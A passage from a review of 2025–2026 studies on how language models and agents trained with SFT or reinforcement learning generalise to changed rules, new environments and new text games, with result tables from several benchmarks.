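Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure to training prompts that never vary. If every prompt gives the jack the value 10, the model can ignore the stated value and still be right. They checked this with a "fake environment", which announces a new rule but scores answers by the old one. In their other task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on a single prompt solved 98% of the puzzles with the usual commands and none with renamed commands. It scored 93% in the fake environment, so it was still playing well but using the old command names.

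The remedy was to vary the stated rule during training. After training with randomly renamed commands, the model succeeded on 84–92% of puzzles with new names. The card game gave a more complicated result. These are Qwen2.5-7B's success rates in percent:

| Training | Face cards worth 10, as in training | All worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 | Some cards worth 14–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, one rule | 61 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
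| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 7 | 3 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, one rule | 95 | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied rules | 96 | 93 | 89 | 84 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93 | 80 | 80 | 69 |

Varying the rules in the answer-only training raised the score from 23% to 71% when face cards were worth 5, but only from 6% to 7% when they were worth 11, 12 and 13. The resulting model could follow a new rule but couldn't do arithmetic with numbers larger than any in its training. Lin and colleagues therefore class the 11–12–13 test, which Chu and colleagues used, as combining a new instruction with greater difficulty. The models that wrote out their reasoning handled both.

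These results don't establish that SFT is better than reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on the task with reinforcement learning. The study also selected the checkpoint with the highest average test score for each method. In Sokoban, the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles, so it was a weak baseline.

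Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the amount of data matters too. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, while SFT normally sees one correct answer. When they gave SFT the same total number of attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it generalised about as well as reinforcement learning. It did better than reinforcement learning with the best mixture of sources, nine tenths of which came from the model trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment involved no agents and no changed rules, so it bears more on the general claim than on the card game.

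### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, held out whole environments. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one of five environments and then tested the agents in all five. The tasks are shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), making Minecraft items (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI). These are the larger model's scores in percent:

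| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised agents' scores by an average of 41 points in the environment they were trained in and 3.4 points in the others. This is a larger version of the swap design. Every environment is used for both training and testing, so differences in difficulty cancel out. On the same tests, agents trained in other environments scored an average of 38 points lower than agents trained in the test environment.

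The 38 points are not all due to new dynamics, because the environments also differ in their goals, commands, feedback and the background knowledge they require. BabyAI, for example, lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent trained on BabyAI came to rely on that list, which would explain why its WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. SearchQA training helped on WebShop, where good search queries are also useful. SearchQA agents also had a limit of five turns in training but 20 in every test, so they may have learned to stop early.

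A second experiment changed only the tasks within an environment. Xi and colleagues sorted tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. On WebShop, the 7B agent trained on easy tasks scored 88.1% on easy tasks and 77.5% on hard ones. The agent trained on hard tasks scored 87.9% and 81.4%. By the swap calculation, difficulty lowered scores by about 8.5 points and lack of practice by only about 2, so skill transferred well between easy and hard tasks within WebShop.

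### Environments that were in an earlier stage of training

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments (ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban or ScienceWorld) and tested it in the other three. In their main comparison, all 12 scores in the other environments fell, by about four to five points on average. The exact average is uncertain because the paper gives both 30.5% and 17.8% as the WebShop score after training in ALFWorld.

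Three of those environments were not new to the model. It could hardly solve any ScienceWorld tasks at first, so Liu and colleagues began with SFT on examples from ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. Only Sokoban was absent from this warm-up. They also ran the experiment from a model that had skipped the warm-up and had only a short spell of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The table shows how success in two environments changed after further reinforcement learning on WebShop:

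| Tested in | Without the warm-up | With the warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, in the warm-up | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| Sokoban, not in the warm-up | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |

The warm-up protected the skills it covered but seems to have left performance on Sokoban more vulnerable. A researcher who knew only about the reinforcement learning would call both environments held out and might attribute the difference in performance to their rules. Pretraining can cause the same mistake on a larger scale, and outsiders usually can't check what the pretraining data contained.

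Liu and colleagues also noticed that training in environments with longer observations and longer tasks harmed performance in other environments less. With only four environments, many other differences could explain this, so they tested one factor by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes. In ALFWorld, for example, the text might say that a wall is blue. Total success in the other environments rose in all six comparisons. With the warm-up, the relative gains were 7%, 33% and 6% for training in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban. Without it, the paper reports gains of 33%, 36% and 43%, but its scores and formula give 20%, 22% and 30%. The tests were the same whether or not training included the added text.

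Training in ALFWorld raised WebShop success by about 6 points for Xi and colleagues' 7B model but lowered it by at least 8 points for Liu and colleagues' warmed-up model. The second model had already been trained on WebShop, so it may have had more skill there to lose, but the experiments also used different base models and training settings.

### Learning across several attempts

An agent may do better in an unfamiliar environment if it has been trained to learn from failed attempts. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained models to do this with a method called ORBIT. The model plays three episodes of the same task, keeps the whole history in its prompt and earns a reward for each success. A failed early attempt can therefore lead to rewards in later episodes if it reveals something useful.

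The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and the test games were a maze and Mastermind. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates in the third episode, in percent:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 27 |
| Reinforcement learning on single episodes | 45 | 21 |
| ORBIT | 55 | 59 |

ORBIT and the model trained on single episodes used the same five training games, so ORBIT's lead comes from its training method. The study compares scores on the two test games with those of specialised algorithms but gives no comparable scores for the training games, so it can't show how much skill was lost between the training and test games.

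The test games are also less novel than the split suggests. Mastermind players use feedback on each guess to find a hidden sequence, much as Wordle players do to find a hidden word. Mastermind and mazes are also familiar from ordinary text. The maze prompt explains how to move, so the agent only has to discover the map.

Qwen3-14B, a larger model trained with ORBIT, matched GPT-5.2 on the two test games. The comparison probably favors Qwen3-14B slightly, because the experiments with different model sizes used the checkpoint with the best third-episode test score. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.2, so its score doesn't show what current models can do.

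### The same games with the rules hidden and stated

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 new text games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Another changes the classic logic puzzle in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In this version, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them, so the classic rules would mislead a model that relied on them. Many games have a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their steps.

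In the most informative experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the same games with and without a short description of the rules and goal. It won 69 of 70 with the description and 18 without it, so most of its losses without it came from not knowing how the games worked. Because the description gave both the rules and the goal, the experiment can't separate failure to find the goal from failure to find the transition rule.

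The strongest model in the main test, Claude Opus 5, won 50 of the 70 games, and Qwen 3.6 27B won one. Most models played each game once, and the runs ended in August 2026. A month later, *Schema* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra won more of the 21 public games and lost fewer lives with a method that builds a program to represent the unknown environment. The August scores are therefore not an upper limit on what models can do.

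DiG-bench has no training set, so it has no ID–OOD gap. Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into seven tiers by how hard they were for models, so models necessarily do worse in the upper tiers. They published three games from each tier and kept 49 private. Gemini 3.1 Pro won at similar rates on the public and private games, which is some evidence that the two sets were equally hard for it.

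At least one person beat each of the 70 games on a first attempt. The study used the players' results only to confirm that every game was winnable. The results don't show that a typical person would win all 70, and some of the players came from puzzle-solving communities.

New games reduce but cannot eliminate the risk that a model has encountered the rules before. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models on so many interactive environments that a short new game may resemble a mixture of old ones.

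### Learning a game by playing it repeatedly

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 new text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times and can use what happened in earlier episodes, but their model weights stay fixed. Each score is a percentage of a reference score for the game. Exact calculations support 14 of the 20 reference scores. Four are estimates, and those four games account for a third of the total weight.

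The researchers also recruited 21–30 college students for each game. In the table, "best episode" is a player's highest score in each game, averaged across games. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are *harnesses*, software that connects a model to the game and manages its tools and memory.

| Player | Best episode | Average episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
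| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 |
| All human participants | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top humans reached higher peak scores than any agent. But they chose the top human separately for each game after seeing the scores, whereas each agent's figure averages its peak scores from three attempts at learning the game. The average human participant scored lower than ten of the eleven models tested in OpenCode. Agents could also run programs, but the human players couldn't.

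The choice of harness can affect scores as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6-SOL scored 17 points higher with Codex than with OpenCode, a difference about as large as the gap between many of the models. A score for GPT-5.6-SOL would therefore be hard to interpret without the name of the harness.

Finding a rule didn't always lead to a good score. In a game about assigning hotel guests to haunted rooms, Claude Opus 5 correctly listed the taboos but filled the rooms greedily and left no safe place for a later guest.

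In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change from one episode to the next while the underlying rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared this with a control in which the same instance repeats. The table shows the average improvement per episode, in points:

| Agent | Same instance | Changing instances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
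| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier episodes | −0.49 | −0.41 |

Claude Sonnet 5 learned much more slowly when the instances changed. In one game, it tested each new boss's preferences again, while Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses. Harder later instances are unlikely to explain the slower learning, at least on average, because they should also have made the agent with no memory worse in the right-hand column, and its slope was nearly the same in both columns.

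The agent with no memory also helps show what pretraining contributes. It averaged 36.6% of the reference score across all 20 games while carrying nothing over between episodes. Some of that comes from luck and from what it learned within an episode, but some may come from general knowledge that fit the games. Its score didn't rise with repeated play. When the same model's prompt included the full history, its score rose by 11.4 points between early and late episodes. That improvement is better evidence of learning the hidden rules than the score itself.
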